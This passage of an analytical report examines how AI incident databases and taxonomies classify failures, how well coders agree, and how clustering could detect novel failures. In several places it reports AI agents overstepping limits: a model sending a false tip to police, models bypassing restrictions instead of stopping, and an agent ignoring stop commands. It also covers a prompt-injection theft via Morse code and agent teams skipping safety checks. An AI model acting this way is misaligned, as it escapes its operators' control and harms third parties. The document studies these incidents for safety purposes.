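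In a hierarchy where each fine category has one parent, moving to a coarser level can never raise the estimate. Each coarse category with a single report contains exactly one fine category with a single report, so the coarse level cannot have more single-report categories than the fine level. A low estimate from a coarse taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that few new failures remain.

A fine taxonomy can make the estimate misleadingly high. If careless editors give each of 20 familiar reports its own new code, the number of singles rises from 80 to 100 and the estimate from 8 to 10 percent. Repeated reports lower the estimate, because a new failure that five newspapers cover no longer counts as a single. Counting each incident once avoids this. Forcing reports into existing categories also lowers the estimate, since a mix-up filed under "wrong dose" is counted as an old type.

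The formula assumes that future reports will come from the same mixture as past ones. A major product launch can change that mixture overnight, and the estimate cannot predict what the new product will add. It also gives a harmless curiosity the same weight as a fatal accident. The formula is probably most useful for tracking one database over time at a fixed level of detail. If the editors revise the taxonomy, they need to recode the older reports before comparing the figures, because splitting a few categories could raise the estimate even if the incidents had not changed.

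## How coarse are the AI incident taxonomies now in use?

AI incident taxonomies are far coarser than MedDRA. The most detailed list of harms among the main schemes has 69 categories, while MedDRA had 25,592 Preferred Terms in 2022. Even so, many of the AI categories are nearly empty, because the databases are young and a few familiar kinds of incident make up most of their records.

Three public collections matter most. Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative. It had 759 incidents in September 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), and its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). Agarwal and Nene also found 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in the AI, Algorithmic,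 and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The largest collection is the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers events from the news automatically and listed about 18,935 in November 2026. That total includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not done so.

| Scheme | Main categories | Catch-all labels | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
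| CSET harm taxonomy (AIID) | 16 named sectors, 3 autonomy levels and many other fields | "other" and "unclear" | A new edition appears and the old one stays online |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (AIID) | Lists of system goals, technologies and technical failures | None among the most common labels | Its contributors maintain it |
| MIT risk taxonomies (AIID) | 7 domains with 23 subdomains, plus 3 causal axes | "other" on the causal axes only | A language model can reclassify every incident |
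| OECD common reporting framework | 29 questions, including one with 7 named harm types | "other (specify)" on 13 questions | Countries may adapt it |
| AIAAIC harm taxonomy | 9 harm types with 69 specific harms | None among the 9 types | A volunteer working group revises it |

### The AI Incident Database

AIID records incidents in finer detail than any of its taxonomies captures. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to store the full text of each report without rewording it. Editors also tag the developer, the user, the harmed party and the systems involved, usually with both a specific name and a broader class. For example, they tag an incident involving the robotaxi software Waymo Driver with both that name and "automated driving systems", so analysts can count incidents at either level.

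Editors can add tags as needed. The guide's October 2026 version expanded the vocabulary for topics such as AI agents and AI coding assistants. Under that version, editors should also drop "unknown" tags, which are uninformative and distort totals. If a scam's operator has no known name, the tag should be "scammers". But older incidents don't automatically get new tags, so a new tag can create the same false surge as a new MedDRA term.

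These tags record who and what took part. For the harm and its cause, AIID relies on taxonomies from outside contributors.

The first taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Its current edition has 70 criteria, according to Perset, Aranda and Rispal's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Two annotators classify each incident independently. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, some categories have very few incidents. When incidents are sorted by sector, information and communication has 82, arts and entertainment 35, and transportation 28, but six of the 18 rows have three or fewer, including "other" with 3 and "unclear" with 1. Among the bases for unequal treatment, race has 43 incidents and family status has 1.

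Each of these lists is short, but combining them quickly produces very fine categories. The sector chart contains 268 labels in 18 rows. Splitting each row by the three levels of autonomy would make 54 cells, with an average of about five labels each.

*Adding structure to AI Harm* explains that CSET designed its underlying framework for users to customize, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) taxonomy is one customized version. The database still hosts the taxonomy's first edition, which has separate counts and its own severity scale. An analyst therefore has to check that a category's meaning stayed the same before following it from one edition to the next.

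Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the only one of the three with a detailed list of technical causes. Public reports seldom include these, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is "generalization failure", which means that a system performs poorly on cases unlike its training data. It is labelled "known" in 68 incidents and "potential" in another 24. The most common goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18), which suggests that annotators have mostly covered older incidents. A taxonomy of causes would be well suited to showing that a pharmacy assistant and a travel assistant share a defect, but only if somebody had annotated both.

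The MIT risk taxonomies have the widest coverage. Their categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks that researchers have described. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model assigns these categories to incidents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows results for 988 incidents, with counts for the five largest domains and subdomains. Subtraction gives most of the other counts.

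| Domain | Incidents | Largest subdomain | Rest of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation: 193 | 84 in disinformation and surveillance, 6 in cyberattacks and weapons |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | Lack of capability or robustness: 253 | 8 in four subdomains |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation: 115 | 104 in two subdomains |
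| Misinformation | 109 | False or misleading information: 105 | 4 in one subdomain |
| Privacy and security | 76 | Not listed | 76 in two subdomains |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 together | Not listed | 40 in eight subdomains |

The subdomain "Lack of capability or robustness" covers any failure to perform reliably and holds 253 incidents, a quarter of the total. The other four subdomains in its domain hold eight incidents between them. Those four include two that many safety researchers worry about most, AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. An unfamiliar malfunction would fit most easily into "Lack of capability or robustness".

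The causal axes are coarser still. The timing axis puts 958 of the 988 incidents after deployment, so it barely separates them. Each causal axis has an "other" label, which covers 8 incidents for the responsible entity, 8 for timing and 12 for intent. These small counts don't show that few incidents were new, because the label also covers ambiguous cases and the domain axis has no such label. CSET's labels are more informative because they separate "other", for an incident that fits no category, from "unclear", for a report that lacks details.

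The counts change quickly. A newer set in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has 426 incidents in the domain for malicious actors, or 35 percent of the total, which implies a total of about 1,200. Fraud and scams account for 329 of the 426. The domain for socioeconomic and environmental harms has never had more than three incidents in a year.

Automatic classification makes a taxonomy easier to revise, because a model can apply the new version to every old report. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) announced plans to reclassify the whole of AIID with a different model and clearer instructions. Reclassifying fixes outdated codes on old incidents, but it can also move incidents between categories when nothing about them has changed. An analyst looking for a trend would need both sets of labels. The update also says that the model must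 assign each incident exactly one domain and one subdomain, even if the incident combines two familiar failures.

### Why one database has several taxonomies

AIID's founders decided early on against a single official classification. When the first CSET taxonomy went online, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that reasonable people would have good reasons to classify an incident differently, and he invited readers to write their own taxonomies. AIID therefore stores each incident once and keeps each taxonomy's labels separate. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the taxonomies as serving different research goals.

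The main advantage of using several taxonomies to catch novel failures is that a failure hidden in one may stand out in another. The cough syrup overdose would be one more case of false information in the MIT scheme, but GMF could record a technical cause. Contributors can also add a new taxonomy without changing the old ones, so existing trends stay comparable.

The design also has drawbacks. Contributors are responsible for their own taxonomies, and each taxonomy covers a different set of incidents. A researcher who wants to combine a GMF cause with a CSET sector can use only the incidents that both groups have annotated. Every extra taxonomy adds categories to test, which means more false alarms unless the analyst corrects for the extra tests.

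The AI Incident Database (AIID) has had written criteria for admitting new taxonomies since May 2025. Its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) asks for a "reasonable number of categories", neither too granular to handle nor too few to be useful. It gives no figure and doesn't ask contributors to show that their categories would reveal a new problem. Several of its other criteria would still help reveal new problems. The policy favors contributors who will keep applying and clarifying their taxonomy, and it asks for unique identifiers and, ideally, a mapping to other major taxonomies. Categories should also correspond to incidents or hazards in the database, so a contributor can include a failure that has not yet caused harm if the database lists the hazard.

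### The OECD and AIAAIC

Perset and colleagues built the OECD's common reporting framework from 88 criteria in four existing systems, including AIID and a portal for product recalls. They kept 10 criteria that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 that filled gaps. Seven of the 29 are mandatory. Two of these are lists for the severity of the harm and its type, such as physical, psychological or environmental. A third list covers how the AI system relates to the incident, with options such as "direct cause" and "failure to act".

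The framework has no list of technical failures. It has fields for recording whether the training data, the model or an interaction between several AI systems played a part, and a short text field for the explanation. The 13 lists with an "other" option also have space for details. The categories are therefore coarse, but the optional fields can provide finer information if people fill them in and somebody reads them.

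A single label in the OECD's monitor can cover a wide range of incidents. Over two days in November 2026, the "economic/property" harm label was applied to a forged takeover bid, job cuts at the airline Qantas, and an AI assistant's accidental deletion of a law professor's lecture notes. The Qantas cuts also shared a task label, "goal-driven organisation", with an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website. That task label would be almost useless to someone looking for more cases of agents breaking into websites, although they could also search each entry's summary.

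AIAAIC's harm taxonomy is finer, with nine types of harm divided into 69 specific ones (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*). An incident can have any number of labels, each marked as actual or potential. Its developers left out causes so that the taxonomy would suit any technology. Like any taxonomy of harms alone, it can't show that a familiar harm has a new cause.

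The group expects to add new harms mostly at the lower level, much as MedDRA grows in its narrow terms. The group considers flexibility more important than stability because the technology changes so fast. That makes sense for recording harms, but frequent changes make it harder to compare counts from year to year. Upkeep may also be a problem, since the first version took hundreds of volunteer hours and the group doubts that this is sustainable.

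The collections also differ in what they include. Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC lists smog from gas turbines at a data center of the AI company xAI, since no AI application caused it. AIID's editors would probably leave it out too, because they ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An apparent rise in environmental harm could therefore appear in one collection and not in another, regardless of their categories.

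### How many incidents are there per category?

The table uses a rough average to estimate what these schemes could detect by counting. It assumes that each incident has one label and that incidents are spread evenly over the categories. It applies the same information component (IC) formula to a product with 5 percent of all incidents, like the invented system X.

| Categories | Incidents | Average per category | Expected for the product | Needed for a flag |
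|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 specific harms (AIAAIC) | 1,009 | 15 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 23 subdomains (MIT, in AIID) | 988 | 43 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 8 harm types, including "other" (OECD) | 18,935 | 2,367 | 118 | 144 |

It would take three or four more incidents than expected for a count to stand out in the average AIAAIC category, and about 26 more in the average OECD category. The OECD's monitor may collect more cases of the same failure because it covers more news, but an analyst would still have to wait longer for the count to stand out. AIAAIC's advantage disappears if the incidents fall under several specific harms.

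Few products account for 5 percent of the incidents in a database. A product with only 10 of the 988 incidents in the MIT set would need 4 of them in a subdomain of average size before anyone could detect the failure statistically.

The categories also vary in size more than the averages show. In "lack of capability or robustness", the product with 5 percent of incidents would need 22 incidents to be flagged, when 13 would be expected by chance. The four small subdomains beside it average two incidents each, one fewer than the minimum for a flag. The MIT scheme has some categories that are too broad and others that are too sparse at the same level, so moving the whole search up or down a level would fix only one of the two problems.

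Even a clear surplus of incidents in one category may reflect how the editors looked for them. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents that AIID added from May to July 2026 into ten informal groups, ranging from 27 incidents for scams and impersonation to 5 for economic harms. He warns against using these counts to judge how often each kind of incident happens. The 148 included many cases of political misinformation from Kosovo, for example, because he had searched the local press for them.

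### What the law requires companies to report

Taxonomies can sort only the events that reach a database. Incident reporting laws affect which events companies disclose, and these laws have their own categories. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including the type of incident and how far a risk has materialized.

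The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. As Agarwal and Nene quote it, an AI system must directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The cause doesn't matter, so a company would have to report a death even if nobody had foreseen how the system would fail. Under draft guidance the European Commission issued in September 2025, indirect harm also counts, such as an injury to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI system's misreading of a scan.

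Article 73, the Act's main reporting duty, applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for these systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

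California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower scope. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, who normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and by certain kinds of conduct
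- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Under either law, an unforeseen failure that causes none of the listed harms would generally not have to be reported. If a pharmacist noticed the wrong cough syrup dose before the child took it, the EU definition would not cover the event. Even the night in hospital might go unreported, since a shop's chat assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. California's fourth category covers a failure that has hurt nobody, but only if it is of a kind lawmakers had anticipated. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires incident reports from developers of the largest models, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

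Voluntary collections can include some of what the laws leave out, though often under a separate heading. The OECD's monitor includes hazards alongside incidents. AIID accepts near misses if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm, so the pharmacist's catch could qualify. But Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a hazard without a specific harmful event as an "issue", and they normally exclude errors that never leave testing. An analyst who searched only AIID's incidents could therefore miss a new failure after someone had noticed it but before it hurt anyone.

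## What happens when a new kind of AI failure is sorted into existing categories?

Researchers learn which categories were missing when they recode stored incidents from scratch. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) did this by hand for 499 incidents from AIID and AIAAIC in which a generative AI system was at fault. Two coders recorded who was harmed, up to two harms per incident, and every contributing failure. They started from published lists of harms and failures and revised the lists when incidents didn't fit.

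The list of harms needed few changes. It began as a merger of two existing taxonomies, one of them AIAAIC's, and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories. The team expanded privacy from a single harm into a category, Privacy & Security, with subdivisions taken from earlier research. Only one harm, which they called "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the literature they had reviewed. It occurs when AI-generated material floods a space intended for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission portals because poor AI-written stories were overwhelming the editors.

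The list of failures changed more. It came mainly from a taxonomy of engineering failures, and the team split one of its categories, implementation failures, into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning and failure to comply with contextual norms. But in many incidents the system worked and somebody had used it badly, so the team added failure modes for these cases. Use-related failures were more common than all the others combined.

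| Stage | Occurrences | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use; poor quality training data; resource demands |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination; failure of commonsense reasoning; failure of safety guardrails; failure to comply with contextual norms; lack of robustness against adversarial prompting |
| Release | 9 | Lack of transparency about capabilities and limitations; unanticipated use |
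| Use | 301 | Malicious use; undisclosed or unwelcome use; improper use; contested use |

The 499 incidents revealed only one harm that the harm list didn't name, but a whole group of causes that the original failure list lacked. Part of the difference is that the harm list already combined two broad taxonomies, while the failure list covered only engineering. The coders also knew the established harms before they read the incidents, which may have made them less likely to notice new ones.

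The coders assigned two causes to some incidents. They recorded both hallucination and improper use when lawyers filed court papers with invented citations, because the harm required both a false output and a lawyer who didn't check it.

### Responses that an earlier taxonomy lacked

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap, but in a taxonomy of how companies, courts and regulators responded to incidents, so its results don't measure how many kinds of failure lack a category.

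The team started from MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which groups 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into 23 subcategories. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted responses from news articles about 9,705 database entries and proposed groupings. The researchers compared these with the MIT list by hand and added nine subcategories. GPT-5-mini then labeled 6,893 entries, and 9,629 of its 23,994 labels, or 40 percent, were in the nine new subcategories.

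Part of that 40 percent comes from additions that only divide an existing category more finely. For example, "Incident investigation" separates inquiries into a particular incident from the testing and incident response that the MIT taxonomy already included. Together with training and support measures, it received 3,222 labels, a third of all labels in the added categories. Coders using the MIT taxonomy could have put many of these under a broader category.

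Other additions cover people and institutions that the older taxonomy left out because it described steps an AI organization could plan for itself. Lawsuits and other actions by courts and police received 1,635 labels. Dividing a list of company safeguards more finely would not create a category for a judge's fine. Denials of responsibility received 288 labels and had no near equivalent in the MIT list. Lawsuits reach the news more often than engineering fixes do, so the new subcategories would probably make up a smaller share of companies' own records.

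Of the 6,893 entries, 67 were labeled only "other." This is weak evidence that the expanded taxonomy is complete, because the model sometimes put entries in categories that didn't fit. For example, it used the label "denial" for an entry in which an engineer interrupted a session to protest, the company's AI executive replied, "I heard your protest, thank you," and the engineer had to leave the hall.

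### Observed features and underlying causes

The missing courts and regulators are an example of a missing axis. An axis is a question that coders answer separately for every incident, such as what harm it did, who responded, or what caused it. Finer categories allow more detailed answers to existing questions, but they don't add new questions.

The most important distinction for incidents is between what people can observe and the underlying causes. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, call these phenotypical and genotypical categories, after the biological terms for an organism's visible traits and its genes. They warn that taxonomies which rely too heavily on observable features oversimplify the data and make underlying factors hard to identify. They recommend, among other things, recording more observable details, such as a system's inputs and outputs and any retraining,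 because investigators can use these to trace the cause.

Adding levels to a taxonomy of harms doesn't have the same effect. Suppose one code covers medicine overdoses caused by product mix-ups, invented doses or misread body weights. If the taxonomy's editors split that code into four by the patient's age, and the three causes occur in the same proportions in every age group, none of the new codes isolates the mix-ups.

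The split also makes the mix-ups harder to detect, because splitting along the wrong axis divides the reports without reducing dilution. If each new code gets a quarter of the mix-ups and a quarter of the total, the mix-ups stand out only half as much by the s/√T rule. With an even split across 100 codes, they would stand out a tenth as much.

A cause axis would also have no label for a cause that nobody has described, but coders would at least have to record something about the cause. If they marked it as "unknown" or "none of these", an analyst could find the unexplained overdoses and read the reports.

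Current taxonomies often classify causes too coarsely to single out an unfamiliar one. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, has 25 subdomains of risk but only eight causal types, which combine three two-way choices: whether a person or an AI system acted, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. A product mix-up, an invented legal citation and a robotaxi's wrong turn could all have the same causal type.

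Grouping incidents by technology can also mix causes. In his roundup of AIID's new incidents, Atherton put 11 under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop. In another, someone used a Morse code message to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens. A third was a ransomware operation that ran on a language model. A reliable stop command might have protected the emails, but it would not have prevented the other two incidents.

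### Where one incident ends and another begins

Before anyone can label an incident, an editor has to decide what counts as one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* describes cases where this was difficult, including one in the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, and the harm had no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the whole scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

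Repeated failures raise a similar problem. AIID's editors proposed the term "variant" for an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident. To apply this definition, an editor has to know the cause. Two crashes of the same car model may have different causes, such as sudden braking and a misread stop sign, but reports often omit the technical details needed to distinguish them. One AIID entry covers a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal Tesla crashes.

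Merging repeated events stops a familiar failure from dominating the counts, but it can also hide a new one. If editors treated all 12 mix-ups by system X as variants of a single incident, the count would be one, too low to trigger a flag. If they attached the mix-ups to an older incident about invented doses, the database would also record the wrong cause. Keeping a count of variants and the text of each report would make both mistakes easier to correct.

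Even a careful editor may be unable to establish the cause. Some facts are available only to the company, and others are lost because nobody kept the logs. Blaming an AI system also means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. AIID's core editing method has no explicit way to record this uncertainty, but the GMF taxonomy has "known" and "potential" labels, which later editors can upgrade or downgrade with new evidence. These labels suit novel failures because editors may at first only be able to guess at the mechanism.

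GMF has the same gap that Li and colleagues found in their original failure list. GMF covers technical failures, so it has no suitable label for a harmful deepfake made by a system that worked as designed.

### How often coders agree

A category is also of little use if coders can't apply it consistently. There is still little evidence on AIID's automatic classifier. In 2025, Mylius reported that about 20 percent of the severity ratings checked in spot-checks differed from a human's by one or two points. In a pilot study that the MIT AI Risk Repository published in June 2026, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents and then settled their differences. The team compared eight language models with the resulting consensus.

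The reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On the seven broad MIT domains, most models came close to the reviewers' level of agreement. On the narrower subdomains, the models that fell short did so by about ten percentage points.

Two coders who choose the same subdomain have also chosen the same domain, so exact agreement is at least as high for domains as for subdomains. The pilot was too small to measure how much the finer labels reduce reliability. It included at least one incident from each existing domain but didn't test how coders handle an incident that fits none of them.

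With clearer instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the reviewers' level on all five sets of labels. But the team developed those instructions on the same ten incidents. The comparison also favored the models, because the team compared the reviewers with each other and the models with the consensus. Each reviewer had helped write the consensus, so would match it more often than the other reviewer's answers.

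Larger tests exist for other kinds of labels. Popchanovska and colleagues had two people label 300 of their entries. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used three coders and GPT-4 Turbo to identify reparative actions (attempts to make amends) in 200 AIAAIC incidents. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and a machine-learning engineer each sorted 20 incidents by type of failure. The decimals in the table are kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages, which don't.

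| What coders labeled | Sample | Between people | Between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, 32 subcategories | 300 entries | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Reparative actions | 200 incidents | 93% | 87% |
| People and groups involved in those actions | 200 incidents | 90% | 79% |
| Failures, six classes | 20 incidents | 1.00 | Not reported |

In the test of responses, the model agreed with each of the two people more closely than they agreed with each other. The two people chose exactly the same labels for only 27 percent of the entries. The people and the model saw only the names of the subcategories, without the definitions, so the result shows that they understood the names in similar ways, but not that they applied the definitions correctly.

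Coders can also agree perfectly on a label that omits the cause of a failure. Both coders in *Evaluation Blindness* filed invented legal citations under their consequence, legal liability, although the mechanism was hallucination. The sample was small enough that agreement could have been luck, since coders who disagree 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of agreeing on 20 incidents in a row.

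Some categories in a taxonomy can be applied much more reliably than others. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities, using a list of 20 security risks. Manual checks suggested that 93 percent of the incidents under prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions hijack a model, belonged there. For weaknesses in the numerical indexes that AI systems search, the figure was 13 percent, largely because the models confused these weaknesses with data tampering. Some categories also overlap, so a deepfake video that spreads political lies could count as misinformation, weaponized abuse or an attack through video.

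For novel failures, the most important test is whether a coder notices that no category fits. In a set of incidents that a reviewer had checked, about 38 percent fit none of the 20 risks, and one of the newer models in the comparison recognized about half of those. Most of the incidents that fit none of the risks were outside the list because they didn't involve a language model vulnerability, so they weren't necessarily new. Lambros and Wilson give conflicting accounts of whether their main classifier could use the label "out of scope" at all. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

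The classifier also did poorly on incidents involving AI agents. Lambros and Wilson applied it to 46 of them from a separate collection, and it reproduced only 26 percent of the label assignments. The set is small, but it contains the kind of recent failure that an older taxonomy is likely to describe badly.

Some researchers avoid unstable fine categories by reporting only broad ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gave a language model the MIT subdomains but reported results only for the seven broader domains, because new subcategories keep emerging. This may be sensible for comparing news coverage between countries, but it leaves out the subdomains, where a new risk is likely to appear first.

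### Two failures from 2026 in an existing taxonomy

Two recent failures show that a coder can lose information about an incident even when every label is defensible. The labels in the table are the author's own and follow Li and colleagues' published definitions. The team column assumes that a group of AI agents delivered flawed software to a company.

| | False police tip | Unsafe team of agents |
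|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Hallucination | Failure to comply with contextual norms |
| Harm | Overburdening ecosystems | Depends on the software |
| Affected party | Organization beyond the end user | End user (organization) |
| Missing from the labels | The model sent the tip itself | The agents checked less because they were in a team |

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a series of unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of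 stopping.

"Hallucination" is the closest failure mode for the model's false tip to the police because it covers false claims that a system presents as facts. But it also covers invented legal citations, which reach a court only if a lawyer files them, so the label wouldn't show that the model contacted the police itself. If the model had bypassed a restriction, a coder could add "failure of safety guardrails", but that wouldn't show the contact either. "Malicious use" requires a bad actor, and nothing suggests there was one. None of the 14 failure modes describes a system that takes an unintended action in the outside world.

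The harm label fits somewhat better, since a tip line takes information from people, though one tip is hardly enough to overburden it. MIT's timing axis would also be awkward to apply, because the model was already available to the public but acted during Anthropic's own testing or internal use.

The other failure comes from experiments, so AIID would probably treat it as a hazard. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

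If a team of AI agents delivered software with a dangerous flaw, someone classifying the incident could choose "failure to comply with contextual norms", which covers systems that don't meet users' expectations. "Failure of safety guardrails" would also be defensible. Both labels suggest a defect in one system, although the same model might have caught the flaw when working alone. The taxonomy's 14 failure modes cover a system, its developers and its users, but not the relations between several agents.

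This omission could lead engineers to fix the wrong thing. Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. An engineer who saw only "failure of safety guardrails" might retrain the model and leave the team's organization unchanged.

Splitting that label into ten narrower ones wouldn't help if all ten still described a single system. A separate field for interactions between AI systems, which the OECD's reporting framework already has, would record the missing fact. For the police tip, a field could record whether the system only produced text or also acted on something outside the conversation. Coders could fill in both fields before anyone had named either failure.

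## Can grouping reports by their text replace fixed categories?

A program can sort reports without a list of categories by grouping similar ones, which is called clustering. Clustering can reveal a failure that has no label yet. But somebody still has to choose between broad and narrow groups by deciding how similar two reports must be to share one.

### How clustering works

Systems that cluster text usually work in six steps:

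1. A language model summarizes each report by answering a set question, such as what the user wanted or what went wrong.
2. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm groups reports whose numbers are close. In the common k-means method, the analyst picks the number of groups, k. The program places k center points, assigns each report to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its reports, and repeats until the groups settle.
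4. A language model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title.
5. The program puts related groups under broader headings to form a hierarchy.
6. Analysts look for groups that are new or growing.

Some systems skip the summary and work from the original words or from codes.

The question in the first step can determine whether a failure is visible. If the cough syrup case is summarized as "the assistant answered from the page of a similarly named product", it could be grouped with the travel assistant that quoted the wrong hotel's terms, although a taxonomy of harms would separate the two. If the summary is instead "the user asked for a child's medicine dose", the case joins a large group of ordinary dosage questions.

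### Symptoms after HPV vaccination

Drug-safety researchers have clustered reports by their codes. In 2013, three countries raised concerns about human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines. Japan reported complex regional pain syndrome, Denmark reported postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up, and the Netherlands reported long-lasting fatigue. The symptoms overlapped, so Chandler, Juhlin and colleagues (2016), in *Current Safety Concerns with Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, tested whether doctors were using different terms for similar cases.

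The team analyzed 39,953 HPV vaccine reports from the World Health Organization's database, each with at least two Preferred Terms. Their algorithm assumes that every report comes from one of several hidden classes, each with its own probability for each term. It assigns reports to classes at random, then repeatedly estimates the probabilities and moves each report to a better-fitting class. Because the result depends partly on the random start, the team ran the algorithm 100 times and linked two reports only if they landed in the same class in at least 90 runs.

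This produced 4,116 clusters, but only 54 had five or more reports. The four largest held 71 percent of all the reports and described known reactions, such as fainting and a sore arm. Four small clusters, with a total of 694 reports, looked relevant to the new concerns. Their most common terms were headache and dizziness, along with fatigue or fainting. Between 44 and 89 percent of the reports in each of these clusters were serious, compared with 24 percent of HPV reports overall.

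Only 15 percent of the 694 reports contained a diagnosis of POTS, complex regional pain syndrome or chronic fatigue syndrome, so a search for those three terms would have missed the rest. Clinicians who read the cases judged 77.5 percent of them relevant. Among girls and women aged 9 to 25, the combination of symptoms appeared in 1.3 percent of HPV vaccine reports and 0.53 percent of reports on other vaccines. The difference remained when the team left out reports from Japan and Denmark. But this test reused many of the reports that had suggested the combination, which probably favored a positive result.

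The clusters show that the reports were similar, but not that the vaccine caused the symptoms. Chandler and colleagues called a causal link uncertain, and the European Medicines Agency had concluded in November 2015 that the evidence did not suggest that the vaccine caused POTS or the pain syndrome.

Publicity can also create a cluster. Ward, Thorsen and colleagues (2019), in *A cluster analysis of serious adverse event reports after human papillomavirus (HPV)*, applied a similar method to 963 serious reports from Denmark and found four clusters. One had 130 reports, 95 percent of them submitted after the start of 2015, including a spike of 45 that December. A television documentary about the vaccine had aired in March 2015, and the European review came out shortly before the spike. Ward and colleagues concluded that media attention and clinics' new focus on these syndromes had probably prompted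 many of the reports. Chandler and colleagues had excluded reports received after January 1, 2015 to limit this effect, but Danish reports had also peaked during a burst of publicity in 2013.

The symptoms are common in any case. In a Danish survey that Ward and colleagues cite, 30 percent of 13-year-old girls had headaches every week and 20 percent felt dizzy. The clusters may also partly reflect how much people wrote. The number of terms per report was one of the main differences between the Danish clusters, with a median of 42 in one and 5 in another. Grouping AI incident reports by their text has the same weakness, since a program may put a long investigation and a two-line complaint about the same fault in different groups.

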